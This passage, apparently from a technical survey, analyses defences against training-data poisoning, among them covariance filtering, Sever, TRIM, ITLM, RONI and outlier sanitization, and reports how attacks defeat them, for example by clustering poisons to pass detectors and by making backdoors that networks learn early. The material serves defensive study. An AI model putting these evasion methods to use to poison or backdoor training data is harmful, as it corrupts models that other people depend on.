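Bahng and Zhang assume that the clean distribution has a variance of at most σ² in every direction and that the attacker can use strong contamination on a share ε of the sample. They state that, given enough data, the filter returns an estimate within a constant times σ√ε of the true mean. The bound does not depend on the number of dimensions.

The proof bounds how far a small group of points can move the mean. If a share ε of a dataset lies at an average distance r from the dataset's mean in some direction, it contributes at least εr² to the variance in that direction. When the variance is at most σ², r is at most σ/√ε, so the group contributes at most εr = σ√ε to the mean. The points that the filter keeps differ from the clean points only by small groups of this kind, which are the poisons that survived, the clean points that the filter deleted and any that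 the attacker replaced. Each group can move the mean by only about σ√ε in any direction, so the total error is also of that order.

The filter doesn't need to identify the poisons. Poisons at distance 10 may all survive, but they do little harm.

No method can improve on the √ε error rate without stronger assumptions. Suppose 99 percent of the values in a dataset are 0 and 1 percent are 10. They may be honest samples from a distribution with mean 0.1 and variance 0.99, or they may come from a distribution that always yields 0, with the 10s planted. The data are the same in both cases but the true means differ by 0.1 = √0.01, so any estimate is off by at least 0.05 in one of them.

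Stronger assumptions about the clean data rule out this confusion. A normal distribution almost never produces a value ten standard deviations from its mean, so for normal data with a known covariance the unavoidable error is on the order of ε, and fast algorithms reach it up to a logarithmic factor. The gradients of real models are not guaranteed to have such light tails, so the √ε bound is the relevant one for training.

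The bound also contains a constant that depends on the stopping rule. Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena (2023), in *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions*, report that the recommended thresholds are about 4.5 and 9 times the clean variance, because a tighter threshold would delete too much honest data. With a threshold of 9 in the example above, an attacker could shift the mean by nearly 0.3 instead of 0.1 without triggering a deletion.

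### How much data the filter needs

The "enough data" condition is demanding. Even without an attacker, the mean of n clean points from this distribution is off by about √(d/n). With 10,000 points in 10,000 dimensions, this error is 1, as large as the error that the poisons caused in the plain mean. Reducing it to 0.1 takes a million points.

Small samples also make the covariance test less sensitive. If the true variance is 1 in every direction, the largest variance in a clean sample of n points in d dimensions is about (1 + √(d/n))², because a small sample is always spread out more in some directions by chance. For d = 10,000 this is 1.2 with a million points, 4 with 10,000 points and 121 with 100 points. The filter's threshold must be raised to allow for this effect, or the filter will delete honest data, but a higher threshold lets the attacker add more variance unnoticed.

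Anderson and Phillips tested the filter and several other estimators on samples with fewer points than dimensions, a case the theory had mostly left aside. They found that the original threshold needed an extra term in √(d/n). With this correction, several methods came close to the mean of the uncorrupted points on artificial normal data. The most consistent was a variant of the filter that scores points along all high-variance directions at once. The advantage shrank when the clean data were far from normal. The corrected methods still often beat the plain mean on embeddings, the lists of numbers that language and image models use to represent their inputs, though Anderson and Phillips note that such data are difficult. When the attacker removed clean points as well as adding bad ones, all the methods made a similar error that was hard to avoid.

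Assuming that only a few coordinates matter reduces the data needed. *Fast Algorithms for Sparse PCA and Robust Sparse Estimation* (2026) extends the filter to this case. It measures error over a limited number of coordinates at a time and looks for excess variance in directions that involve few coordinates.

### Sever

The filter estimates a mean, and training a model means finding parameters at which the mean gradient of the loss is zero. An engineer could run the filter on the gradients at every training step, but each run is expensive. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2019), in *Sever*, run it only after training has finished. Their algorithm, also called Sever, works like this:

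1. Train the model on all the data in the usual way.
2. Compute the gradient of each training example's loss at the final parameters and subtract the average gradient.
3. Find the direction in which these gradients vary most, and score each example by the squared size of its gradient in that direction.
4. Delete examples with high scores, retrain on the rest, and repeat until there is nothing to delete.

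The reasoning is that a group of poisons can move the parameters far only if their gradients are large and point in roughly the same direction. Such a group raises the variance of the gradients in that direction. Poisons with large gradients in many different directions mostly cancel out, and poisons with tiny gradients have little effect.

The theorem behind Sever assumes that, at every parameter setting the learner might reach, the clean gradients have variance at most σ² in every direction and their average lies within σ√ε of the true average gradient. Under these assumptions, Sever returns, with probability at least 9/10, a point where the gradient of the true loss is at most on the order of σ√ε, plus any error left by the ordinary training procedure. If the loss is convex, so that every local minimum is a global one, a small gradient also implies that the loss is close to its minimum.

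The theorem covers strong contamination, though its guarantees for particular models are weaker than this summary suggests. For logistic regression, the extra loss is on the order of ε^(1/4), or 0.32 at 1 percent contamination before constants. For linear regression with reasonably well-behaved inputs, the parameter error is only about √ε, but the theorem requires on the order of d⁵/ε² examples. The drug-design dataset described below has 410 features, so at 10 percent contamination the theorem would require about 10¹⁵ examples. The training set had 3,084, so the practical case for Sever rests on experiments.

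### Spam and drug design

Diakonikolas and colleagues tested Sever on Enron emails, using 4,137 for training and 1,035 for testing, with 5,116 features. The model was a support vector machine, a linear classifier trained to leave a wide margin between the two classes. They generated poisons by running an existing attack, designed to evade outlier tests, with 96 different settings.

The defences for comparison included deleting the emails farthest from the average email, those with the largest losses and those with the largest gradients. Another fitted the model to many random subsets of the data, and the researchers kept the fit with the lowest test error, which gave this defence an unfair advantage.

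With 1 percent of the emails poisoned, Sever's worst error over all the attacks was 7.4 percent, compared with 13.4 to 20.5 percent for the other methods. Sever's error was still more than double the 3 percent error without poisoning.

The second test used ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalizes large parameters, to predict the activity of chemical compounds on a protein. The researchers designed the poisoned data themselves to make the model predict the same value for every compound. With 10 percent corruption, Sever's mean-squared error was 1.42, slightly lower than the best alternative's 1.51. The other methods' errors ranged up to 2.33, and the error on the uncorrupted data was 1.23.

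Histograms of the scores show that the other methods failed because the poisons' distances and losses fell in the middle of the range for clean data. A rule based on either score therefore had to delete many clean examples to reach the poisons. On the drug data, most of these methods did worse than no defence, because deleting clean examples increased the poisons' share of the remaining data.

With 3 percent corruption of the spam data, six of the 48 attacks on Sever worked unusually well, and the worst caused an error of 13.5 percent. The cause was masking. Some poisons were classified correctly after the first round of training, so they had a gradient of zero and a low score. The model started to misclassify them only after Sever had deleted the other poisons. The researchers had fixed the number of rounds at two. With a third round, no attack caused an error above 7.4 percent.

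### Attackers who know about the filter

The worst errors reported above include those from attacks that the researchers tuned against Sever by trying many settings and keeping the most harmful one. This attacker is defence-aware to a limited degree, because it can adjust an existing method but not design a new one against Sever.

Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) tested Sever, which Gautam Kamath co-invented, against a stronger attack in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*. The attacker first chooses a set of bad parameters, then adjusts the poisoned images until their gradients cancel the clean images' gradients at those parameters, so that ordinary training does not move away from them. The experiments used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and measured how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost.

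| Model | Poisons per 100 clean examples | Points lost without a defence | Points lost with Sever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 3 | 22.8 | 12.8 |
| Logistic regression | 10 | 63.8 | 59.8 |
| Fully connected network | 3 | 6.1 | 3.2 |
| Fully connected network | 10 | 9.8 | 7.7 |
| Convolutional network | 3 | 9.6 | 5.6 |
| Convolutional network | 10 | 20.1 | 16.6 |

At the lower rate, Sever recovered a little under half of the lost accuracy. At the higher rate it recovered much less, and for logistic regression hardly anything. Lu and colleagues also limited the poisons' pixel values to the range of the clean images. This made the attack weaker but harder to filter, and Sever then recovered only 1.6 of the 11.3 points that logistic regression lost at the lower rate. The attack did not take Sever into account, so one that did might do more damage.

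Choudhary and colleagues designed an attack against covariance filters. They assumed that the attacker controls some of the gradient vectors directly, as in federated learning, where many devices compute gradients on their own data and send them to a central server. An attacker who can only plant training examples has less control over the gradients. In low dimensions, the attack caused an error on the order of √ε, the largest order the filter's guarantee allows.

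To save computation in high dimensions, earlier implementations cut the gradients into blocks of, for example, 1,000 coordinates and filtered each block separately, and the attack exploited this shortcut. The covariance matrix of d-dimensional data has d² entries, and finding its top eigenvector by the standard method takes time proportional to d³. Choudhary and colleagues estimated about 150 seconds on one processor core for d = 10,000, and training a neural network requires this computation at every step with a far larger d.

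Each block then allows an error of about √ε, and these errors add up to about √(εd), so the total error again depends on the dimension. With 20 percent of the vectors corrupted, the accuracy of several models fell from over 80 percent to below 10 percent. Earlier attacks in the same conditions had lowered accuracy by less than 5 percentage points.

Two of the same researchers later helped remove the need for the shortcut. In *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*, Lee, Kolluri and colleagues (2025) replaced the exact eigenvector with a fast randomized approximation. The running time of their filter, RandEigen, grows roughly in proportion to the size of the data, so it can process the whole gradient at once. It was about 15 times faster than the earlier filter with 1,000 dimensions and more than 300 times faster above 8,000. It also doesn't require the clean variance in advance,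 because it stops when its results converge instead of at a fixed threshold.

Lee and colleagues report that RandEigen blocked ten attacks, including the one by Choudhary and colleagues, and reduced accuracy by at most 2 points when there was no attack. Their proof requires a contamination fraction below 1/12, though RandEigen still worked at 20 percent in their experiments. They also warn that limiting the error in the average gradient is not a complete defence, since an attack might still succeed through small changes at each step.

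### Model size and the geometric median

Many robust training methods use the geometric median of the gradients, which takes less computation than a covariance filter. Hoang (2024), in *The poison of dimensionality*, proves that an attacker can gain complete control over a large model trained this way, even though the attacker cannot move the geometric median arbitrarily far.

The theorem concerns linear and logistic regression with D parameters, H honest examples and P poisons. It assumes that the honest inputs have no preferred direction, that D is at least 1,024 and that H is at least 6,272 × D ln D. If

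D ≥ 169H²/P²

then for any parameters the attacker chooses, with a probability of at least 1 − 2/D, there are P poisons that make those parameters a stationary point. This means that the geometric median of the gradients is exactly zero there and training stops if it reaches that point. Hoang proves the same for a rule that shortens every long gradient to a fixed length and averages the results.

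The proof uses the same balance of forces as the example at the start of this section. At the attacker's chosen parameters, the honest gradients point towards better parameters on average, but each has a large random component. After each gradient is scaled to length 1, their average has a length of at most 12/√D. With an allowance for sampling error, the H honest examples together pull with a strength of at most 13H/√D. The attacker supplies P examples whose gradient at the chosen parameters is zero. These can hold the geometric median at zero against a pull of up to P, so it stays there if P ≥ 13H/√D, which is the condition in the theorem.

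For linear regression, such poisons are easy to make and hard to detect. Their inputs can come from the same distribution as clean inputs, and their labels are the predictions of the attacker's target model.

With one poison for every hundred honest examples, the bound is about 1.7 million parameters. The assumption about H is much harder to meet, since a model of this size requires about 150 billion honest examples. Hoang gives an alternative condition for smaller datasets, P ≥ 728√(H ln D). With a billion honest examples and 10 million parameters, this condition requires about 92 million poisons, or 8 percent of the data. These constants make the theorem irrelevant to most real linear models, although they may be far larger than necessary.

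Hoang's experiments suggest that the problem starts earlier. With 5,000 honest examples and up to 5,000 parameters, adding parameters to a poisoned linear regression first reduced its error, then increased it. Two poisons were enough to seriously damage the largest models. However, the experiments used the median and trimmed mean of each coordinate instead of the geometric median, and the attacker inserted gradients directly.

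A second limit is that the theorem does not show whether training would reach the attacker's parameters from an ordinary starting point. Hoang also claims that, without any defence, a single poison can lead to any chosen parameters in both linear and logistic regression. For logistic regression, this conflicts with a result of Lu and colleagues, who show that some parameters are out of reach below a minimum share of poisons. Their argument is sound, because in logistic regression the component of an example's gradient along the parameter vector is bounded in one direction. The theorem about the geometric median still holds, since it needs only poisons with a zero gradient, such as an input of all zeros.

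The vulnerability comes from the geometric median and not from high dimensions alone. In linear regression with normal inputs, at parameters a distance δ from the true ones, the average honest gradient has length δ, and the standard deviation of the honest gradients is at most 1.41δ in any direction, however many parameters there are. With enough data, a covariance filter makes an error of at most a constant times 1.41δ√ε, which is smaller than δ if ε is small enough, so the filtered average still points towards the true parameters. Hoang's zero-gradient poisons would only shrink the plain average by a factor of 1 − ε, without changing its direction, though other poisons could easily make it point the wrong way.

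### Which assumptions hold for deep networks

Sever's theorem does not require a convex loss, so it formally covers neural networks. Its assumptions are much harder to satisfy there.

The clean gradients must have moderate variance in every direction, and there must be enough examples to measure it. Lee and colleagues say modern networks typically have more than 2³⁰ parameters, about a billion, while a training step averages the gradients of perhaps a few thousand examples. Their bound doesn't include the dimension explicitly, but it is a multiple of the largest standard deviation, in any direction, of the clean gradients in the sample. In the example with unit variance and d = 10,000, that standard deviation is about 11 for a sample of 100 points. Multiplying by √ε = 0.1 gives 1.1, which is no better than the geometric median's error of 1.01.

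Real gradients probably fare better than this, because their variance tends to be concentrated in relatively few directions. But that concentration creates a different problem. Diakonikolas and colleagues acknowledge that Sever works best when the largest variance is small, whereas real data often have a few directions of very large variance and many of small variance. If variation in the clean data makes σ large, the bound σ√ε is loose, and poisoned points can go undetected in the directions where clean gradients already vary widely.

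The defender must also know how much to delete. The theorem uses the clean variance σ², and the experiments used the true contamination fraction ε. For the drug data, Sever deleted a fraction ε/2 of the points in each of four rounds, for a total of twice the number of poisoned points. The owner of a real dataset doesn't know ε and has to guess. RandEigen doesn't require knowing σ, but its guarantee still holds only if ε is below a stated limit.

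The theorem guarantees that Sever finds parameters at which the gradient of the true loss is small. The most important assumption is that such parameters give a good model. This holds for a convex loss, but the loss of a deep network has many stationary points, so a bad model can also have a small gradient. A network with a backdoor can have a low loss on clean data and a gradient close to zero, which would satisfy the theorem's guarantee. A model can also fail on a group that makes up a tiny part of the clean data while the gradient stays within the bound, because the group contributes little to the average gradient.

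## Robust losses and trimmed training

Sever uses the gradient of every training example and the direction in which those gradients vary most. Robust losses and trimmed training use only the loss of each example, a single number that training computes anyway. A robust loss reduces the influence of examples that the model fits badly, and trimmed training leaves them out. Both depend on the poisons being among the badly fitted examples.

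### What a robust loss limits

In linear regression, each example has an input x and a target y, and its residual r is the target minus the model's prediction. The example pulls on the slope with strength ψ(r) × x, where ψ is the M-estimator's score, the derivative of its loss. Huber's loss and the absolute loss |r| keep ψ(r) bounded, but neither limits x.

Suppose 80 clean points are evenly spaced on the line y = x, with x between −1 and 1. An analyst fits a line through the origin, so the slope is the only parameter, and its correct value is 1. The table shows the fitted slope after an attacker adds 20 points in one of two places.

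| Method | 20 points at (0.5, −1,000) | 20 points at (10, −10) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared loss | −315 | −0.974 |
| Huber's loss, k = 1.4 | 0.475 | −0.977 |
| Absolute loss | 1 | −1 |
| Best trimmed fit, leaving out 20 points | 1 | 1 |

The robust losses help a great deal against extreme targets. Huber's loss gives a slope of 0.475 even if the bad points' targets are −1,000,000. With the absolute loss, each point pulls on the slope with strength |x|. The clean points pull towards 1 with a combined strength of 40, and the bad points pull the other way with a combined strength of 10, so the fit stays at 1.

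At (10, −10) the poisons have a combined pull of 200, and both robust losses do slightly worse than the squared loss. *Computation of Least Trimmed Squares* (2026) notes that a single high-leverage point, meaning one with an extreme input, can distort a least-squares fit arbitrarily. Here, a single poison with x above 40 would be enough to do the same to the absolute-loss fit.

An attacker limited to ordinary inputs can still succeed by adding enough poisons. At x = 1 each poison pulls with strength 1, so with the absolute loss 41 poisons at (1, −1) outweigh the 80 clean points. With Huber's loss, the slope shifts gradually as poisons are added because their limited pulls add up, which is why its slope in the first column is 0.475 and not 1.

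Two experiments on real data, both including records of patients' doses of the blood thinner warfarin, gave opposite results for Huber's loss. Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, made poisons by taking real records and moving each target to the opposite end of its allowed range, leaving the features unchanged. At a poisoning rate of 2 percent, the average error rose from 8.49 to 10.99 for ridge regression but only from 8.40 to 8.46 for Huber regression. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, let the attacker choose features and targets together to do the most damage. At poisoning rates of 4 to 20 percent, Huber regression gave errors up to 3.28 times as large as those of undefended ridge regression.

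The poisons differed in number as well as design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of design, but design probably explains much of the contrast. Müller and colleagues' poisons had outlying targets at ordinary inputs, which Huber's loss can handle, while Jagielski and colleagues found that the most effective poisons lay near the corners of the range of inputs.

### Losses that level off

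A loss can also stop growing altogether. If the analyst replaces r² with the smaller of r² and a constant μ, a point with a large enough residual adds only μ to the total, so the fit is the same as if the point had been deleted. *Computation of Least Trimmed Squares* uses this fact to connect such losses with trimming.

With μ = 1, the total loss in the second column of the table reaches its minimum of 20 at the true slope of 1, where only the poisons contribute. But it also has a local minimum of about 53 near a slope of −1, and a training procedure that starts there can get stuck there. A loss that levels off can therefore ignore high-leverage points, but the analyst may not be able to find its minimum.

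Classifiers usually minimize the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to an example's label. This loss already limits each example's pull on the model's output scores to a fixed maximum. The generalized cross-entropy, which Zhang and Sabuncu proposed in 2018 for data with wrong labels, also multiplies each example's pull by p^q, where p is the probability that the model gives to the label and q is a constant between 0 and 1. With q = 0.7, an example with p = 0.01 keeps only 4 percent of its usual pull, and one with p = 0.9 keeps 93 percent. The loss therefore protects the model from labels to which it gives a low probability, but a poisoned example that the model has already learned keeps almost its full pull.

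### The best trimmed fit and the search for it

Least trimmed squares fits a line to only the h points with the smallest squared errors. *Least trimmed squares regression with missing values and cellwise outliers* (2026) gives three quarters of the data as a typical h, which lets the fit withstand up to 25 percent bad points. Finding the exact best line requires searching over subsets of the data as well as slopes, and the number of subsets is enormous. The usual shortcut, as *Outlier detection in regression* (2023) describes it, alternates between two easy steps, fitting a line to the current subset and choosing the h points with the smallest errors as the next subset, until the subset stops changing.

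In the example with 20 poisons at (10, −10), the analyst wants to leave out 20 points and starts with a fit to all 100. The slope is

(26.7 − 2,000) / (26.7 + 2,000) = −0.974

where 26.7 is the sum of x² over the clean points. At x = 10 the line predicts −9.74, so every poison has a residual of only 0.26. The clean points have residuals up to 1.97, and the 20 largest all belong to clean points with |x| above about 0.75. The procedure drops those 20 points and refits. The slope becomes −0.989, the poisons' residuals shrink to 0.11, and the same 20 clean points have the largest residuals again. The procedure stops there with all 20 poisons in the training set.

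The best trimmed fit is the line with slope 1, which has zero error on the 80 clean points. The procedure instead found a line with a total squared error of 44.7 on the points it kept. The estimator is therefore robust in this example, but the procedure for computing it fails.

The result depends on the starting line. If the procedure starts from any slope above −0.82, such as 0, all 20 poisoned points have larger residuals than any clean point, and the first round removes them. Starting from a line through one randomly chosen point succeeds 80 percent of the time, because one clean point is enough to determine the slope. An analyst can start from many small random subsets and keep the result with the lowest trimmed error. This becomes harder with more parameters, because the starting subset must contain more points and all of them should be clean. *Computation of Least Trimmed Squares* instead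 searches for the exact solution by branch and bound, which rules out whole groups of subsets at once.

### TRIM

Two algorithms from 2018 brought this alternating search to machine learning with bad data. Jagielski and colleagues developed TRIM for linear regression. It assumes that the training set contains n clean points and p poisons, and that the defender knows p. It first fits the model to n randomly chosen points, then alternates as above until the loss stops falling.

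Jagielski and colleagues prove that TRIM always stops after a finite number of rounds. They also prove a bound on the best trimmed fit, which holds for any poisons as long as p is smaller than n. For some set of n − p clean points, the average squared error of the best trimmed fit is at most

n/(n − p) × (the loss of a model trained on clean data only)

The search could choose the n clean points, so the best subset's total loss cannot be larger than theirs. At most p points in the best subset are poisons, so at least n − p are clean. The total loss on these clean points is at most n times the clean model's average loss, and dividing by n − p gives the bound. With 20 poisons per 100 clean points, the factor n/(n − p) is 1.25.

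The bound leaves out up to p clean points, on which the error can be any size. It also applies only to the best trimmed fit, and TRIM may return a worse one, as Jagielski and colleagues acknowledge. In the example, the clean model has a loss of zero, so the best trimmed fit must have zero error on at least 60 clean points. The line on which the search gets stuck has an average squared error of at least 0.74 on any 60 clean points. TRIM's random start would almost never help, because it succeeds only if the starting 80 points include at most two of the 20 poisons. The chance of that is about one in 10¹⁵.

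TRIM did very well on real data. Jagielski and colleagues tested it on warfarin doses, loan interest rates and house prices, against attackers who knew the training data and the learning algorithm. Without a defence, the attacks raised the mean-squared error to as much as 155.7 times its clean value. TRIM kept it within 1 percent of the clean value for both ridge regression and the Lasso. RANSAC, an older robust method, left the error at 4.66 times the clean value in one comparison. It repeatedly fits a model to a random sample and rejects the model if too many other points lie far from it. TRIM probably succeeded partly because every feature of both clean and poisoned points lay between 0 and 1, so no poisoned point could have as much leverage as the point at x = 10.

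The tests also favoured TRIM in two ways. The attackers optimized their poisons against ordinary regression, not against TRIM, and the defender knew the number of poisons. Müller and colleagues poisoned three datasets at a rate of 4 percent and ran TRIM with guessed rates between 0 and 10 percent. Test error rose both when the guess was too low, which left poisons in the data, and when it was too high, which removed useful clean records.

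The iTrim method runs TRIM with increasing guesses of how much of the data is poisoned and watches the training loss. The loss falls steeply until the last poison is removed and then flattens, so iTrim picks the guess at the bend. With 2 percent of poisons in the warfarin data, the median error across seven kinds of model was 11.07 without a defence and 8.51 with iTrim, compared with 8.49 on clean data. This works because flipped targets produce extremely large errors. An attacker who accepted less damage per poison could choose targets with moderate errors, and the bend would be harder to see.

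### Iterative trimmed loss minimization

*Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization* (Shen and Sanghavi, 2018) applies the same alternation to any model with a loss, including neural networks. Its algorithm, ITLM, can start from a model trained on all the data. In each round it keeps a fixed share of examples with the lowest current loss and trains again on them.

For linear regression, each round of trimmed training provably at least halves the distance between the current parameters and the true ones, apart from a term that depends on the noise in the clean data. The proof assumes that the attacker can choose the bad targets freely but does not control the inputs. The share of clean examples must exceed a constant threshold, and the algorithm must keep a smaller share of the data than the clean share. Every large subset of the inputs must also determine the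 parameters about equally well.

The example with poisons at x = 10 violates this last condition, because the sum of x² over 80 points that include the poisons is more than 70 times the sum over the 80 clean points. Even when all the conditions hold, the noise term doesn't vanish as the dataset grows, and Shen and Sanghavi confirmed in simulations that the error stops falling. *Trimmed Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Robust Learning in Generalized Linear Models* (2022) later proved a sharper error bound for the iterative method with bad targets. The bound is nearly proportional to ε, which is close to the best that any method can achieve.

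In their main experiments, Shen and Sanghavi trained a neural network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They gave some images wrong labels, either at random or systematically. In the systematic case, all mislabelled images of a class received the same wrong label. The table gives the percentage of test images the network classified correctly.

| Wrong labels | Ordinary training | ITLM | Training on clean examples only |
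|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, systematic | 86.6 | 90.0 | 91.7 |
| 40%, systematic | 62.0 | 81.0 | 90.1 |
| 10%, random | 86.1 | 90.3 | 91.7 |
| 50%, random | 64.7 | 82.5 | 89.3 |
| 70%, random | 49.6 | 64.7 | 85.8 |

ITLM recovered more than half of the lost accuracy in every row except the last. The researchers set it to keep a share of the data 5 percentage points below the true clean share, so they again used knowledge that a real defender may lack. On a small sample of handwritten digits with 10 percent systematic errors, ordinary training reached 92.4 percent accuracy. ITLM reached 92.7 percent with the same 5-point margin, but with a 15-point margin it reached only 90.6 percent, worse than no defence.

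Nobody designed these wrong labels to defeat ITLM, and most images of the same kind are labeled correctly, so a network that has learned the general pattern gives the mislabeled images a high loss.

### Rejection on negative impact

A defender can also measure how much each example harms the model. Rejection on negative impact (RONI) trains a model with and without a given example and compares the two on held-out data. If adding the example lowers accuracy by more than a threshold, the defender rejects it. Researchers proposed RONI for a spam filter attacked with emails that contained every word in the dictionary. A single such email could do visible damage.

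Jagielski and colleagues point out that RONI doesn't suit problems in which each point has a small impact. In the regression example, removing one of the 20 poisons only changes the slope from −0.9737 to −0.9723 and lowers the average squared error on clean data by 0.14 percent, because the other 19 keep the line where it is. With noisy data, no threshold could separate such a poison from a clean point.

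RONI's held-out data may also contain poisons, and RONI must train a model for every example it tests. In Jagielski and colleagues' experiments on the house-price data, RONI took 15.7 seconds and TRIM took 0.02 seconds. In one of their comparisons, the error with RONI was 18 percent higher than that of ridge regression with no defense.

Targeted attacks are also a problem because they may hardly affect average accuracy. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) reports that RONI is generally effective against indiscriminate attacks but misses most targeted poisons with a low negative impact. A target-aware version detected more but still missed most. The best results came from starting with a high threshold and lowering it each round as the data became cleaner. An attacker can respond by making poisons with even less impact.

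### High loss in deep networks

In the regression example, the poisons had low losses because their inputs were extreme. With deep networks, an attacker has easier ways to give poisons low losses.

One reason is that a large network can fit nearly every example it trains on, including wrong ones, so towards the end of training the losses of clean and poisoned examples are all close to zero. In the first rounds, Shen and Sanghavi therefore stopped training early, when the network had learned the general pattern but not yet the exceptions. Müller and colleagues saw a related effect in regression. An attack that placed poisons at the corners of the input range damaged linear models, but with 10 percent poisons a neural network's error rose only from 0.051 to 0.055. The network could fit both the poisons and the real data because few real points lay near those corners. Fitting the poisons did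 little harm there, but a network can learn a backdoor in the same way.

Clean-label poisons are easy to fit because their labels are plausible. Even a model trained only on clean data may give them a low loss.

The examples that do have a high loss are often clean. A photograph from an unusual angle or a patient with a rare condition resembles little else in the data, and the network learns such cases late or not at all. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) also notes that clean datasets always contain some hard examples. A defence that drops the examples with the highest losses removes these first, as the search in the regression example removed the clean points farthest from the centre.

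Experiments on backdoors disagree about whether poisoned images have higher or lower loss than clean ones. Shen and Sanghavi put a small mark on 250 images and labeled them as a target class, so that they made up 5 percent of that class and about 0.5 percent of the training set. Early in training, the network was less accurate on these images than on clean ones. In four tests, ITLM left out 2 percent of the data, and the attack success rate fell from 96–98 percent to 0.1–1.3 percent, while accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed. Without early stopping, the results were poor.

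*Anti-Backdoor Learning* found that, in all nine attacks it examined, the average loss fell much faster on backdoored examples than on clean ones during the first few passes through the data. The stronger the attack, the faster it fell. The paper explains that the backdoor is an easier task than the real one, since a trigger is simple and always predicts the label. Its defence therefore flags examples with low early loss and makes the network unlearn them. Against such attacks, trimmed training would keep the poisons and discard clean data, which would increase the poisons' share of the training set.

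The number of poisons may explain the disagreement. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a large comparison of backdoor attacks and defences, confirms that the loss usually falls faster on poisoned examples than on clean ones, and that the loss on poisons falls faster still when there are more of them or the trigger is stronger. Shen and Sanghavi's 250 marked images may have been too few for the network to learn early. BackdoorBench also found cases with BadNets, the patch attack described earlier, in which the poisons' training loss was no lower than that of clean examples but the trigger still worked on test images. If the loss depends on the number of poisons and the strength of the trigger, the attacker can influence whether the poisons have high or low loss relative to clean examples.

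A defender who misjudges whether poisoned examples have high or low losses can do worse than chance at selecting clean data. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) tested how well existing methods pick a clean subset from poisoned data. One method treats examples with low losses as suspicious. On data with flipped labels, 69 percent of the examples it selected were clean, compared with 83.3 percent for a random choice, because the examples with flipped labels had high losses. It also did worse than a random choice on Narcissus, a clean-label backdoor attack (82 percent against 90), but slightly better on Poison Frogs, another clean-label attack (92.4 percent against 90).

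Recent work has mostly moved away from dropping the examples with the highest losses, although surveys still include the older methods. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) lists ITLM and the generalized cross-entropy among training-time defences, and concludes that most such defences remain largely ineffective against clean-label and stealthy backdoors. It cites studies from 2021 and 2022 for this conclusion.

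*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) tested newer defences, including several that divide the training data into trusted and suspicious parts. These defences lower accuracy because they always treat some examples as poisoned, even when the dataset is clean. Every existing defence in the comparison failed under some attack settings, either because the backdoor survived or because accuracy dropped. The paper's own method, TR, keeps every example and adds a shallow side branch to the network. This branch quickly learns the trigger because the trigger is easy, which leaves the main branch to learn from harder examples. The paper reports attack success rates near or below 1 percent for TR. Like *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, TR relies on the network learning the trigger early, so a backdoor that the network learns slowly would directly test both methods.

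## Removing outliers before training

Trimmed training leaves out examples while the model is learning. Data sanitization instead removes them beforehand with an automatic test, so engineers can train on the remaining data in any way they like. The rationale is that a poison can change a model only if it differs from clean data, so deleting the points that look different should remove most of the harm. Sanitization fails if the attacker can make damaging inlier poisons, which pass the test.

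### Score, threshold and feasible set

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) describes every such test with a score and a threshold. The score s(x, y) measures how unusual a point with input x and label y is. The defender deletes points that reach the threshold τ, which might be set to remove the most unusual 5 percent of each class. The feasible set F contains every possible point that scores below τ, and the defender trains on the data in F.

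A poisoned point inside F stays in the training set, even if it might look odd to a person. An attacker who knows the rule can therefore search F for the most damaging points.

Koh and colleagues tested five scores on linear classifiers with two classes. The centroid of a class is the average of all points with that label.

| Detector | Score of a training point |
|---|---|
| Distance to centroid | distance from the centroid of its class |
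| Slab | the same distance, measured only along the line that joins the two centroids |
| Loss | its loss under a model trained on all the data, without filtering |
| Singular-value | size of the part of the point that lies outside the data's main directions |
| Nearest-neighbour | distance to its fifth-nearest neighbour |

The main directions are the smallest set of directions that accounts for about 95 percent of the data's total squared size. The defender has no trusted data, so it calculates all five scores from the poisoned dataset.

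### Poisons that vouch for one another

An attacker can defeat the nearest-neighbour test by repeating a point. If six poisons are identical, the fifth-nearest neighbour of each is at distance zero, so each gets the lowest possible score. In the earlier example with 10,000 independent measurements, two clean points are typically about 141 apart, so the six poisons would look like the most normal points in the dataset even if they lay a thousand units from everything else. Deleting exact duplicates doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker can add a little noise to each copy. Copies one unit apart would still score far below any clean point.

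Grouping the poisons also helps the attacker evade two of the other detectors. If many poisons sit in one place, their direction can become one of the data's main directions, which the singular-value score leaves out. The covariance filter instead treats those directions as suspicious. The loss detector can also miss grouped poisons, because fitting one odd point barely reduces the total training loss, but if fitting it also fits a hundred others, training will do so and all of them will have a low loss.

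The two centroid-based detectors are harder to fool because a few points barely move a centroid. Suppose there are three poisons for every 100 clean examples, the two classes are equal in size, and all the poisons carry the same label. The poisons make up 3/53 of their class, so they move its centroid by 5.7 percent of their distance from the clean centroid. The attacker also has to keep that distance within the detectors' limits.

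### The attacker's optimization problem

Koh and colleagues write the attack as a search for a set of poisons that will

maximize the test loss of θ̂

subject to three conditions:

- there are ε poisons for each clean example;
- every poison lies in F;
- θ̂ minimizes the training loss on the clean data and the poisons together.

Here ε is the ratio of poisoned to clean examples, so "3 percent" means three poisoned examples per 100 clean ones, or 2.9 percent of the full training set. The attacker knows the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure.

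The last condition makes the problem hard because the defender's model changes each time the attacker moves a poisoned point, so a direct search has to retrain the model at every step. Koh and colleagues developed three ways to approximate the solution.

The *influence attack* repeatedly adjusts the poisons to raise the test loss. It uses the influence formula from the first section to estimate how a small change in a poison would affect that loss. The attacker moves the poisons slightly in the direction that raises the loss, returns any that have left F to the nearest point inside it, retrains and repeats. Each step requires a lot of computation with the Hessian, and the search can get stuck where no small step raises the loss.

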